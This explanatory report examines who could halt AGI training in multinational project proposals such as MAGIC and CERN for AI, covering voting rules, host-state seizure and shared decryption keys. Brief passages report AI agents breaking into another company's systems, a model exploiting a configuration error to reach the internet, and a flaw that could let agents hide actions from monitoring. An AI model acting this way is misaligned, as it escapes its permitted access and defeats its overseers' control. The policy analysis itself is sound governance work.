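# The right to halt development in proposals for a multinational AGI project

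## What a right to halt AI training is, and why it can conflict with protection against seizure

In a multinational AGI project, the governments of several countries own or oversee the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the whole range of human work. As of early December 2026, such projects appear to exist only as proposals. Each proposal has to give somebody a right to halt, meaning the authority to stop the training of a model that looks dangerous. Each also has to deal with the risk of seizure, in which the host state, the country where the project's data centres are, takes sole control of the machines or the models in breach of the rules. These needs often conflict, because arrangements that make a project easy to stop quickly tend to make it easy to seize as well.

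### Training runs, weights and compute

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. In training, computers set the weights by running the model on examples or tasks, measuring how badly it did and adjusting the weights so that it does slightly better. They repeat this for weeks or months, and the whole process is called a training run. The later stages often use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model learns by trial and error, as ETV Bharat explains in *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026).

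Compute means the specialised chips and data centres used to train AI. A frontier training run, which trains a model at least as capable as the best existing ones, takes an enormous amount of it. The American company OpenAI used more than 100,000 graphics processors to train GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to Axios (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). That many processors fill large buildings and draw as much electricity as a town, and nobody can hide them or move them quickly.

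The weights are a file, and anyone who has the file and enough compute can run the model. Operators also save copies of the weights at intervals during a training run, so stopping the run does not undo it. Anyone with the last saved copy and enough compute can continue training from there.

People disagree about what counts as AGI, so any rule that takes effect when AGI arrives, including a right to halt, would probably start with a dispute over whether it has arrived. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, defines AGI as a system, or collection of systems, that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than the relevant humans at any level of expertise. Under its draft treaty, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when a system meets that definition. Axios reported that Greg Brockman,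 OpenAI's president, already believes his company has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra counts as AGI. Rules about particular training runs are easier to apply, since a run has a date, a place and a size.

### Starting, continuing, stopping and resuming

A project's rules have to cover four decisions: whether to start a training run, whether to let it continue, whether to stop it, and whether to resume it after a stop. If a vote needs more than a simple majority, it matters whether members are voting to continue or to stop, because a minority can block either motion.

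Suppose a project has nine members with one vote each, and important decisions need two thirds of the votes, which is six. If the members must vote to stop a training run, any four can keep it going by withholding their votes. If the run instead lapses at set points unless the members vote to renew it, any four can end it in the same way. The default therefore determines whether the members who want to stop or those who want to continue have to win six votes, even though the membership and the threshold are the same.

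*People must remain in control of the future*, an OpenAI essay of 30 November 2026, proposes a default of this second sort for the whole industry, under which developers should pass successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text (A News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The essay is not binding, but if adopted as a rule, its proposal would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

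A right to halt training also needs a rule for restarting it. Suppose that five of the nine members can halt a run but six must agree to restart it. Four members could then make a pause permanent, even though four are too few to order one. If the halt instead has an expiry date, the run restarts unless enough members vote to extend the halt. A proposal that only gives a council the power "to pause development" doesn't specify how a run restarts. Members may fight hardest over that decision, since by then their machines will be standing idle at great expense.

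### Authority and physical ability

A right to halt is the authority, under the project's rules, to stop training. It differs from the physical ability to stop training, and either can exist without the other. A council may vote to stop a run, but guards at the data centre could keep its inspectors out while the run continues. A host state can cut the electricity without asking any council. Even a state outside the project may have some physical means of stopping it. Forethought lists cyberattacks and strikes on data centres among the threats that other countries could make if the United States set out to build AGI alone.

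Inside a company, the managers who can order a halt normally also control the machines and pay the people who run them. They keep that control only as long as the government lets them. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Rose Hadshar (2026) write that a government has far more hard power than a company on its soil, can monitor what the company does, and can take control by force or threaten to. They expect that a government would intervene in this way if a private company came close to AGI first.

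A multinational project with its machines in one country would be in much the same position as that company. Unlike the company, it would have a treaty, and breaking it would damage the host's diplomatic relations. But the police and soldiers nearest to the data centre would still take orders from the host.

### Who can halt training in 2026

The companies that train frontier models can now halt their development, and OpenAI did so twice in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it would slow development of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI's preparedness framework required the slowdown, so the authority for it came from a document the company had written itself.

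OpenAI also paused some frontier training after agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post of 1 September, the pause lasted two weeks. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, while the company held back certain larger RL runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, with new safety and security requirements, but it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs when the post appeared. Other research and work on customer products continued throughout, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A halt can be partial, so a project's rules would have to specify which runs an order to stop covers.

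The second pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. The pause began about 20 September, based on the length reported in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume training, and outsiders had only a limited view of its defences. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The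 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

A company that stops training alone puts itself at a disadvantage to its competitors. OpenAI writes that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep to comparable standards. This problem is among the stronger arguments for a joint project. Forethought reasons that a project with a monopoly, or at least a long lead, could slow down at moments when a company in a race could not.

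Governments also hold some powers. In the European Union, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The strongest measures are in *Article 93* of the Act, as published by the European Commission. The Commission may request that a provider comply with its obligations, restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw the model or recall it. It may also request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The EU can fine companies that break the rules or cut off their access to its market, according to AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*.

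After the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission threatened to use these powers. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists on 11 September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first public mention of recall in connection with actual incidents. The Commission's first formal step had been much milder. In August, the AI Office sent providers requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates these to 24 August, while Mondaq dates them to 29 August.

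All of this concerns the European market. Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run, though a lawyer might argue that "mitigation measures" could include a pause in training. If a company trains a model abroad and uses it only in-house, the Commission has nothing to recall. Market access still gives the Commission serious leverage over a company that wants European customers, but it would give less over a project that governments had built for their own security.

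There is less evidence for the United States. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay Astra. In November, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development, as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither statement shows whether the federal government already has the legal power to stop a training run.

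### Where the conflict arises

Forethought wants an AGI project to be able to pause, at least for a few months at a time, and it wants no single country to end up in control of superintelligence. Most people who favour such a project would probably want both, but the project's buildings can bring the two goals into conflict.

If all the machines are on one site, one order to the staff or one switch at the substation can stop everything, and inspectors have only one place to watch. But the state that hosts the site can surround it in an afternoon and will then have all the compute and, unless some further protection exists, the weights too. A single site is therefore easy to stop mainly for the host, because the other members can stop it only if the host lets their order through.

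If the data centres are spread over several countries, a host that seizes the ones on its territory gains less. A host with a third of the data centres gets a third of the compute, and the other members keep enough to continue without it. However, a complete halt then requires the cooperation of several hosts. If one refuses, it can take the last saved copy of the weights and continue training more slowly on its own machines. Spreading out the data centres also does not by itself divide the model. If every site has a full copy of the weights, a state can take the whole model from any of them.

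A kill switch is a device or procedure that shuts down or disables a data centre from a distance. If foreign members hold the switch, a host that seizes the data centre may find that the machines no longer work. But the switch also lets those members stop the host's work when it has broken no rule. The treaty can forbid this, but the members would still be able to do it, and using the switch in a trade dispute would stop the training run as effectively as using it for safety. A host that foresees this has a reason to refuse the switch or to look secretly for a way around it.

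The stakes rise as the project succeeds. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if AI begins to speed up AI research, the first project to build AGI might become able to automate nearly the whole economy and disarm other military powers without bloodshed. They call this speculative, but a host that believed it would be most tempted to seize the project around the time the other members had most reason to want a halt.

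### Shared keys and the k-of-n rule

The two aims do agree under one arrangement. Suppose that the project encrypts the weights and divides the key among *n* holders, in such a way that any *k* of them together can unlock the weights and any smaller number cannot. Every run needs a fresh unlocking. Then:

- any *k* holders can run the model;
- any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can prevent a run.

The second line follows from the first. If *m* holders refuse, *n* − *m* remain, and the refusal succeeds when fewer than *k* remain. The smallest such *m* is *n* − *k* + 1. Forethought suggests that, if the technology allows it, two thirds of the nine founding members in its proposal should have to agree before anyone can decrypt the weights. Any six of the nine could then run the model, and any four could prevent it.

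When *k* is at least two, a host that holds one share cannot use the encrypted weights alone, so the rule guards against seizure. It also gives a minority a means of halting that requires neither a switch nor the host's permission. Raising *k* strengthens both protections but makes obstruction easier. Running the model takes *k* consents and blocking it takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, so each additional consent required reduces the number of refusals needed by one.

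Some invented probabilities illustrate the trade-off. In what MacAskill and Hadshar call a very simplified model, the leader of a democratic country has a 20 per cent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If four such leaders would all have to join in, and their inclinations are independent, the chance that all four want to do so is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. The table applies the same assumption to nine key holders, and also assumes that each has a separate 20 per cent chance of refusing consent for its own reasons.

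| Consents needed, of nine | Refusals that prevent a run | Chance that enough holders would join an abuse | Chance that enough holders would obstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 86.6% | under 0.001% |
| 5 | 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.3% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 1 | under 0.001% | 86.6% |

The percentages are illustrative rather than forecasts, because leaders influence one another, allies tend to move together, and a crisis that tempts one government may tempt several. But the same pattern would hold with other numbers. Unanimity protects almost perfectly against abuse but makes it likely that someone will block the work, while a threshold somewhat above half keeps both risks fairly low.

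Keys and switches also differ in what happens when nobody acts. A training run that needs fresh consent stops if the key holders don't respond, while a run under a kill switch continues. This matters in a seizure because a host that cuts the cables to the outside world may disable a switch, but it cannot obtain a missing share of a key by doing so.

Under this arrangement, encryption protects weights in storage, but training has to use and change them constantly, so a host that enters the facility during a run may be able to read them unless the hardware itself keeps them sealed. The keys do not protect the compute, because a host that seizes the machines without usable weights can still train a new model on them. They also cannot make a host keep the electricity on. The host's consent is one of *n* when the project wants to run the model, but the host can also stop the work by cutting the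 power, which the formula leaves out.

### Four test situations

The proposals variously rely on votes, the location of sites, switches and regulators outside the project. Four situations show how the proposals differ.

1. *Most members want to stop, and the host wants to continue.* The members may have every right to halt and no means of enforcing it. What matters is whether anything besides the host's good faith connects their vote to the machines, and whether the host's own votes are enough to defeat the motion before it gets that far.

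2. *The host wants to stop, and most members want to continue.* The host can usually bring the stop about on its own territory, whatever the rules provide. The other members can go on only if they have a usable copy of the weights and enough compute elsewhere. If they do, the host has stopped its own share of the project and lost its influence over the rest.

3. *The host takes the machines for itself.* Votes no longer count for much. The outcome depends on what the host actually gets, which might be working machines, usable weights, both or neither, and on how fast the other members can disable whatever it has taken.

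4. *One member, not the host, wants to stop alone.* It may have seen a danger that the others dismiss, or it may want a concession on some unrelated matter. A rule that lets one member halt the project serves both purposes equally well, and a rule that prevents the blackmail also silences the warning unless the lone member can persuade others to join it.

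## MAGIC, a single laboratory with a worldwide monopoly

The most centralised way for states to develop AGI together is to let one laboratory do it and forbid everyone else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes this. An international treaty would create the consortium, and its one secure facility would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Member states would share the benefits. The paper leaves open whether governments would agree and what legislation a ban would need.

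Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a monopoly because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They think it would therefore be too late to audit a system once its developer had finished it, which is what some proposals of the day relied on. They conclude that somebody must watch the training and be able to abort it, and that this requires a single centralised facility. The last step is the weakest, since inspectors could in principle watch several facilities at once. Hausenloy and colleagues later accept that MAGIC might consist of several laboratories.

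### The halt on everyone else

The ban on outsiders has no end date. Each member state would enforce it by requiring the cloud companies on its territory, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers, to prevent any training run above a limit. In a footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual arithmetic steps. Another footnote describes a version with two limits. Developers above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", would face closer monitoring, reporting duties and audits by their own government. Training above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", would be prohibited by default.

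The suggested limit of 10²⁴ operations was close to the frontier in 2023, when the ban would have held the industry about where it was. The limit is now so far below the frontier that the ban would stop every frontier developer. OpenAI used more than 100,000 processors for GPT-6 Astra. If 100,000 processors each did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an assumed but ordinary figure for recent AI chips, together they would do 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the limit in about seven hours. A month of such training would use roughly a hundred times the limit.

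Cloud rules would not cover a developer that owns its data centre, so members would also track advanced chips, for example in a directory. They would withhold the chips, the designs and the manufacturing equipment from states that stay outside the treaty or break it. When the paper appeared, the compute researcher Lennart Heim estimated that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough compute for a state-of-the-art model. Hausenloy and colleagues expect that number to grow as chips become cheaper. They also expect better algorithms to achieve more with the same compute, so they want the limit to fall over time. Each reduction would bring more developers under the ban and make it harder to police.

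A state that wanted to cheat would be in charge of its own cloud companies, so a lot depends on how the members check on each other. The paper makes them responsible for verifying each other's compliance but says little about the method beyond comparing it to international nuclear inspection.

### The halt on MAGIC itself

MAGIC's mandate would restrain its own work. It would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, which was then the best available. If that succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems. If it could not prove a system safe, it "would stop building and wait for new evidence and breakthroughs".

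Taken literally, this is a strong rule. Stopping is the default, whoever wants to continue has the burden of proof, and work resumes only when there is new information. But once a training run is under way, the burden shifts to whoever wants to stop it, since Hausenloy and colleagues want methods in place to abort training "if there are signs of dangerous capabilities".

The MAGIC paper does not say who would decide to halt development. It names no board, no voting procedure and no test for "proven safe". Its footnotes cover the thresholds, the monitoring of chips, site security and precedents such as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but not this question. The main text does propose a "monitoring agency" to ensure that the best safety techniques are in use. However, the agency has no stated power to stop anything, and it is unclear whether it would be part of MAGIC or separate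 from it. Later proposals, such as *A CERN for AI*, have boards that approve each increase in scale.

The omission matters because "proven safe" has no agreed meaning. One member might want a mathematical proof that the system stays within fixed bounds, while another might accept the judgment of a panel of experts. They could disagree in good faith, on the same evidence, about whether the mandate requires a halt, and nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute. In practice the laboratory's management would probably decide, as OpenAI's did in 2026.

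Secrecy would make it harder for the members to intervene. Researchers would work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of imprisonment. The plan also allows many states to join the moratorium while only a few take part in the most advanced research. Many member states might then have nobody inside the facility who could warn them that a run looked dangerous.

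### Neutral ground

The plan relies on the choice of host state to protect MAGIC from that state. MAGIC would need a "geopolitically and geographically neutral and secure location", and a footnote gives Singapore as an example, for its technological expertise, technocratic governance, stability and strong relationships with both the United States and China. The other precautions, which include an isolated network, encrypted hardware, biometric locks and patrols, make sense against spies, thieves and accidental leaks, but would do much less against a host government that commands the local police. Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would employ the guards.

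A neutral host would help somewhat. Neither superpower would have the machines on its soil, so neither could take them without acting against a third country. A small host that depends on trade would also have much to lose if it broke the rules, and the members could apply their chip controls to it as they would to any other state.

A neutral host would still physically control the site. Its government might be on good terms with both superpowers when it signs the treaty but lean towards one of them ten years later. A small host might also be unable to refuse a powerful partner that demanded access, and the partner would then get the facility without openly seizing it.

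The monopoly also makes the facility more valuable to whoever seizes it. A state that seized one of several frontier laboratories would still have to compete with the others. After years of a successful moratorium, a state that seized MAGIC would have the world's only frontier models, because every other country would have kept to smaller training runs. Those countries could repeal their bans, but they would start well behind.

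Hausenloy and colleagues offer an alternative to the single site, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with independent scientific direction. They suggest it because diverse approaches would probably speed up progress on safety, not as a guard against seizure. They add that the network would involve further trade-offs for security and control.

The paper does not specify whether the laboratories would be in different countries. If they were, a host country that seized one might still get a complete model, since each laboratory would follow its own scientific direction. One laboratory might also judge its system safe after another had stopped, so an order to halt would have to bind all of them, and the plan has no body to issue one. *Intelsat for AGI*, a later proposal, spreads its sites across countries and adds technical locks.

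### Later versions of the plan

In *Taking control*, written for the British government's AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2023) would have MAGIC enforce the compute limits and maintain a "kill switch" alongside its research. The kill switch is mostly an administrative procedure. Officials watch for dangers and raise an alarm, and regulators then tell the developer or its compute provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills to find out how long this takes.

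The procedure is meant for companies. Miotti writes that MAGIC itself could develop powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" have compelling affirmative evidence that they can do so safely. This comes closer than the original paper to naming who decides, since it seems to require the consent of both groups. But it leaves open which leaders would have to agree, how many of them, and whether they could withdraw their consent during a run. MAGIC would also set and update the limit above which only it may train, so it would decide the extent of its own monopoly.

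*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) followed with a draft treaty that starts with the ban and leaves the joint institution to later negotiations. Parties would prohibit developing, possessing or using any system above 10²⁴ FLOP, and AGI of any size. They would also commit to negotiating in good faith over an international agency that would enforce the treaty, study highly powerful AI and adjust the limits. The agency could lift the moratorium given compelling evidence that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

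The draft contains no explicit exemption for a joint laboratory and no voting rule for the agency. It allows a party to withdraw at six months' notice if that party believes extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

The title page of *Taking control* lists Miotti at ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In 2024 ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a three-phase plan that changed the order further. In Phase 0, countries adopt laws and create institutions that should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Phase 1 adds international institutions to keep those controls from collapsing under geopolitical rivalry. Phase 2 is for the science and engineering of powerful AI that stays under human control.

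This plan still includes a joint laboratory, called GUARD, a global project in Phase 1 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. In Phase 0, independent national regulators, not GUARD, would have the power to permit or stop development. They would license models above a certain size and could shut down a training run or a whole project.

Companies may have to carry out the shutdown themselves. A reader in the online discussion of *A Narrow Path* quoted a passage saying that, in an emergency, a compute provider or an AI developer "can be called upon to shutdown the model". The reader worried that a company would be slow to do something so costly to itself, and suggested giving the regulator control of the shutdown and letting the company sue for damages if it was needless. A joint laboratory might hesitate for the same reason if its own staff had to carry out a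 halt.

An undated policy brief from ControlAI also relies on national regulators. It proposes turning several governments' AI safety institutes into independent authorities that license frontier developers before, during and after development. If the same rules applied to a joint laboratory, the host state's regulator would normally have jurisdiction. The host would then have both the legal authority and the physical means to halt the project, and the other members would have neither unless the treaty gave them a say.

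### The objection to exempting MAGIC

A moratorium on AGI makes sense only if nobody yet knows how to build it safely. If so, the consortium's researchers don't know either. On this view, their exempt project is as risky as any other developer's, because international ownership does not make training runs safer.

Hausenloy and colleagues respond that MAGIC's mandate would be to build AI as safely as possible rather than as soon as possible. It would start with narrow scientific tools, such as extensions of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and would move to general-purpose systems only if its work so far seemed safe enough. They argue that safer designs carry a "safety tax", meaning that they are less capable, so unsafe systems win in a competitive market. A laboratory without competitors could accept the lower capability.

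One design in the MAGIC paper is "cognitive emulation", which imitates human-like processes to keep a system's abilities limited and predictable. The paper concedes that substantial empirical evidence for safer architectures is lacking. A footnote argues more generally that humans are human-level systems and do not each cause human extinction.

The answer has some merit even if MAGIC's researchers are no wiser than anyone else's. Suppose that ten companies each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With a single laboratory it is 2 per cent. But this reduction depends on independence. If all ten would fail together because of the same unsolved problem, the total is 2 per cent either way. The case for the exemption is therefore stronger if the danger comes mostly from the number of developers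 and their haste than if it comes from ignorance they all share.

The incentives for joining also put pressure on MAGIC's mandate. States would join partly for the benefits, the largest of which would come from general-purpose systems able to automate much of the economy. Members that had given up their own frontier AI for years would want something in return from MAGIC, which has to wait for proof of safety. Miotti acknowledges in *Taking control* that experts do not currently know how to show affirmative safety. If MAGIC applied its standard strictly, it could not go beyond existing capabilities for now and the exemption would be worth little, but if it relaxed the standard, the objection would apply in full.

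Other proposals limit what the joint laboratory may do, or postpone it. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, envisages a protocol under which only an international joint laboratory may develop very high-risk AI. AI that poses an extreme risk to humanity would remain prohibited, apparently even for the laboratory, until sufficient safety measures exist. The protocol could also set up a separate council for the key political decisions, so that the researchers would not decide alone how far their work may go.

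The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that works on the dangers of superintelligence, proposes halting development first. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a coalition of states would restrict even research that contributes to frontier AI. A globally monitored development project is only one possible condition for lifting the restrictions. Others include a years-long record of success in alignment research and an established consensus that the methods work. This largely avoids the objection, but researchers would have to learn how to control advanced systems without building them, and a supporter of MAGIC could reasonably doubt that they would get far.

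### MAGIC in the four test situations

If most members wanted to stop and the host wanted to continue, the plan has no vote to settle the matter. The members could appeal to the mandate, but they would have no procedure for applying it. The kill switch in *Taking control* would be of little use, since it works by instructing the people who run the machines, who would be on the host's territory. The members could recall their scientists, which might stop the work quickly if the project depended on them. They could also withhold new chips, but the existing ones would keep working.

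A host that wanted to stop against the wishes of the majority would almost certainly succeed. All the world's lawful frontier compute would be within its borders, and if the project's network were isolated, the latest weights would probably be there too, unless the project had stored a copy abroad. To continue, the other members would have to exempt a second facility from their own ban and then build it. If the project instead had laboratories in several countries, the others could carry on when one host stopped. People who fear AI more than delay may therefore prefer a single site.

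If the host state seized the laboratory, it would get working machines and quite possibly usable weights. Encrypted hardware might slow it down, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not propose dividing the keys among the members. Isolating the network keeps hackers out, but it would also close the most obvious route for the members to send a remote shutdown command. The members would be left with sanctions, chip controls, sabotage and force. Miotti's draft treaty requires protection for whistleblowers, defined as people who report to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to a trusted international agency. An employee who saw a seizure coming could safely report only to the agency, which might not be able to act in time.

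A single member that wanted to halt development would have no veto, but the mandate would give it a good argument. It would have to show only that nobody has proved the system safe, not that the system is dangerous, and for now that would be easy. A member could also use this argument to seek a concession on something else. If the others ignored the member, it could leave, but it would then also be free of the ban on training at home. A small state's departure would make little difference to the project. If the United States or China left, the race could start again, so either could probably force a halt by threatening to leave.

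## A CERN for AI, governed by a council of states

The MAGIC proposal named no body that could order a halt. One possible model is the council through which member states jointly govern the very expensive machines at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *CERN for AI*, written by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues in 2024 for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, took up a call by European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen to pool Europe's resources for AI in a similar way. The think tank followed with a full institutional design in 2025. That design would let a minority of states refuse permission for a larger training run, but it does not make clear who could stop a run that has already started.

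### CERN's council and its host states

CERN's founding treaty took effect on 29 September 1954, according to CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*. Its Council sets the laboratory's policy, approves its research and adopts its budget. The original text (FCDO 1960, the British foreign ministry's edition) gives each member state one vote, except on certain activities. A large contributor therefore has no more votes than a small one, unlike in Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, where votes followed investment.

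CERN's treaty makes it fairly hard to drop a programme. Since the amendments of 1971, the Council can remove a programme from the "basic programme", the core of CERN's work, only by a two-thirds majority, and only if no participating state votes against. The default is therefore to continue, although dropping a programme is not the same as switching off a machine. Members could also stop the laboratory by refusing to pass a budget, but that would take months. A slow process is good enough for physics, because a collider does not become more dangerous from week to week.

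CERN's site lies in Switzerland and France. Switzerland granted the laboratory international status in 1955, and France did so after the site crossed the border in 1965, as the CERN Courier recounts. The agreements date from 11 June 1955 and 13 September 1965, according to Overheid.nl (2007), the Dutch government's legal database. They make CERN's premises inviolable, meaning the host's officials may not enter without CERN's consent. In 2003 the Council approved a protocol that extends this protection to the other 18 member states of the time. Switzerland and France did not join it because their own agreements remain valid, CERN explains.

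### What immunity would do for an AI laboratory

If an AI laboratory had the same status, the host's police could not lawfully search it, and the host's regulator could not close it on its own authority. This immunity would remove one of the host's advantages, its legal jurisdiction over facilities on its territory.

Immunity would also make a seizure harder to disguise. A host state could take over an ordinary laboratory gradually, starting with a seemingly routine tax inquiry or safety inspection. If the premises are inviolable, an official's first uninvited entry would break the agreement, and the other members would know that day.

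But the protection is only legal. The host would still control the roads and the visas of foreign staff, and it could cut the electricity from outside the site without breaking the rule on entry. An agreement could forbid this too, but the other members would again have to rely on the host to comply.

Immunity can also protect a laboratory from a host state that has good reason to be alarmed. If the management insisted on continuing a dangerous run, national inspectors would have no right to enter and stop it. CERN and its hosts deal with more ordinary dangers through separate agreements. CERN's *Tripartite agreement* is a draft text on radiation protection and the safety of the facilities. In 2016 CERN, France and Switzerland signed another agreement so that emergency services could reach the site faster, according to the Swiss government's *Signing of the agreement between Switzerland,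 France and CERN on mutual support* (2016).

Under their 1965 convention, each host may also intervene, for specified reasons, on the part of the site in the other's territory, according to a later agreement in the United Nations treaty collection. Members of an AI laboratory could similarly agree in advance which signs of danger would entitle which inspectors to enter and order a stop. A site across a border would also give a second government a lawful reason to have people near the machines, which might deter a host from seizing them.

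CERN's record is weak evidence about whether such agreements would hold if a host state were strongly tempted to break them. Neither host has had much to gain by taking the laboratory, since an accelerator is of little use without the thousands of scientists who work with it. A state that took the weights of a frontier model, however, could copy them and start using them the same day.

### The 2025 design

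Juijn and colleagues left governance for a later report, including how governments would be represented and the project's legal form. Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) answer these questions in *Building CERN for AI*. The founding members would be EU and other European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory would start with research on trustworthy AI and should eventually be able to extend the capabilities of the world's most advanced systems.

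Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a joint undertaking, an EU body for research partnerships between governments and companies, because a treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to set up. EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for European supercomputers, was operating ten months after it was proposed. Joint undertakings normally share the EU's immunities, so their premises within the EU have protection similar to CERN's. A site in Britain, Switzerland or Canada would presumably need a separate agreement.

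Each state would have one political representative on the Member Representative Board, the highest body. The European Commission might have an additional seat and break ties. The board would appoint and replace the Executive Director, decide on new members and approve "significant scaling and dissemination decisions". It would receive a report every quarter but would have no part in daily operations. Petropoulos and colleagues take this division from the European Space Agency, where a council oversees strategy and a director general runs the organisation. They worry that governments with too much influence would favour projects that benefit their own industries.

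The Executive Director would lead a team of five directors responsible for all internal decisions, and could overrule or dismiss the other four. Two boards of independent experts would oversee this team. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the laboratory keeps to its purpose and publish parts of its findings. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on larger models and who should have access to them.

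Two documents would supplement these bodies. The Safety and Security Framework would set capability thresholds and the precautions that apply once a model passes them. If a model became good enough at synthetic biology, for example, the laboratory might have to monitor its use more closely and guard it better against theft. The Responsible Governance Plan would list in advance the events that trigger changes to the institution itself, such as added checks on its management or tighter security clearances. Petropoulos and colleagues want these changes planned beforehand because they expect the laboratory would otherwise have to improvise them under great pressure.

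### How hosting could bring votes

Votes on the Member Representative Board could depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. Petropoulos and colleagues do not specify the formula or the threshold. In their chapter on funding, they suggest that countries with a data centre could contribute more, for instance by financing their own infrastructure. Together, these suggestions would give host states additional votes as well as physical control.

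The effect could be large because data centres account for about €25 billion of the €30–35 billion that the Centre expects the first three years to cost. Suppose ten members spend €32 billion. The hosts pay €25 billion for the data centres, and all ten members share the other €7 billion equally. The members divide half of the votes equally and half in proportion to investment, and a major decision needs two thirds of the votes.

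| | One host pays for all the data centres | Five hosts pay for one each |
|---|---|---|
| Votes of each host | 45.2% | 13.9% |
| Votes of each other member | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Votes of all members without a data centre | 54.8% | 30.5% |
| Can a single host block a decision? | Yes | No |
| Can the members without a data centre block one? | Yes | No |

With one host, nothing passes without its consent. If a halt needed a major decision, the other nine members could not order a halt even if they all agreed. With five hosts, no single host has a veto, but the five members without a data centre, who have the most to fear from a seizure, cannot prevent a larger training run that all the hosts want.

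The project could avoid this by giving no votes for money a country spends on its own soil. It could also require strategic decisions to win a supermajority of the founding members as well as of the full membership, as Petropoulos and colleagues suggest. This would make it easier to block a decision either to scale up or to stop.

### A decision to scale up

Suppose a team has trained one model and wants to train the next with ten times the compute. The team already belongs to an approved programme, whose director defended the plan before a panel of experts during a three-month trial period. The Scaling and Deployment Board examines the increase. The Member Representative Board then votes, and the larger run cannot start without a supermajority.

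The burden is therefore on the states that want to continue. A blocking minority has real power to refuse a run, because the run has not started and the minority can prevent it without access to the machines.

It is unclear whether the experts could also block an increase in scale. In one passage, Petropoulos and colleagues have the Member Representative Board approve scaling decisions "proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board". Elsewhere the experts only offer "advisory recommendations". If every increase needs a proposal from the experts, they can block one that all the governments want by refusing to propose it, but if they only advise, the governments can go ahead against their advice. The founding regulation would have to specify which rule applies.

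A rule requiring the board to approve any significant increase in compute would also have to define "significant". Otherwise an Executive Director who expected to lose a vote could divide a large increase into several small ones, or use the additional compute to further train a model that the board had already approved. Even if the board refused more compute, better algorithms would let the laboratory build more capable models on the same machines, so the refusal would slow the project but not freeze its capabilities.

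Petropoulos and colleagues want procedures for suspending a member's votes and, in serious cases, expelling it. One of their grounds for expulsion is deliberate obstruction of the laboratory's mission. States that voted against every increase for two years would probably see themselves as cautious, but the other members might accuse them of obstruction. Unless the rules protected votes cast for safety reasons, a majority could respond to a blocking minority by expelling some of the states in it.

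### A decision to stop a run

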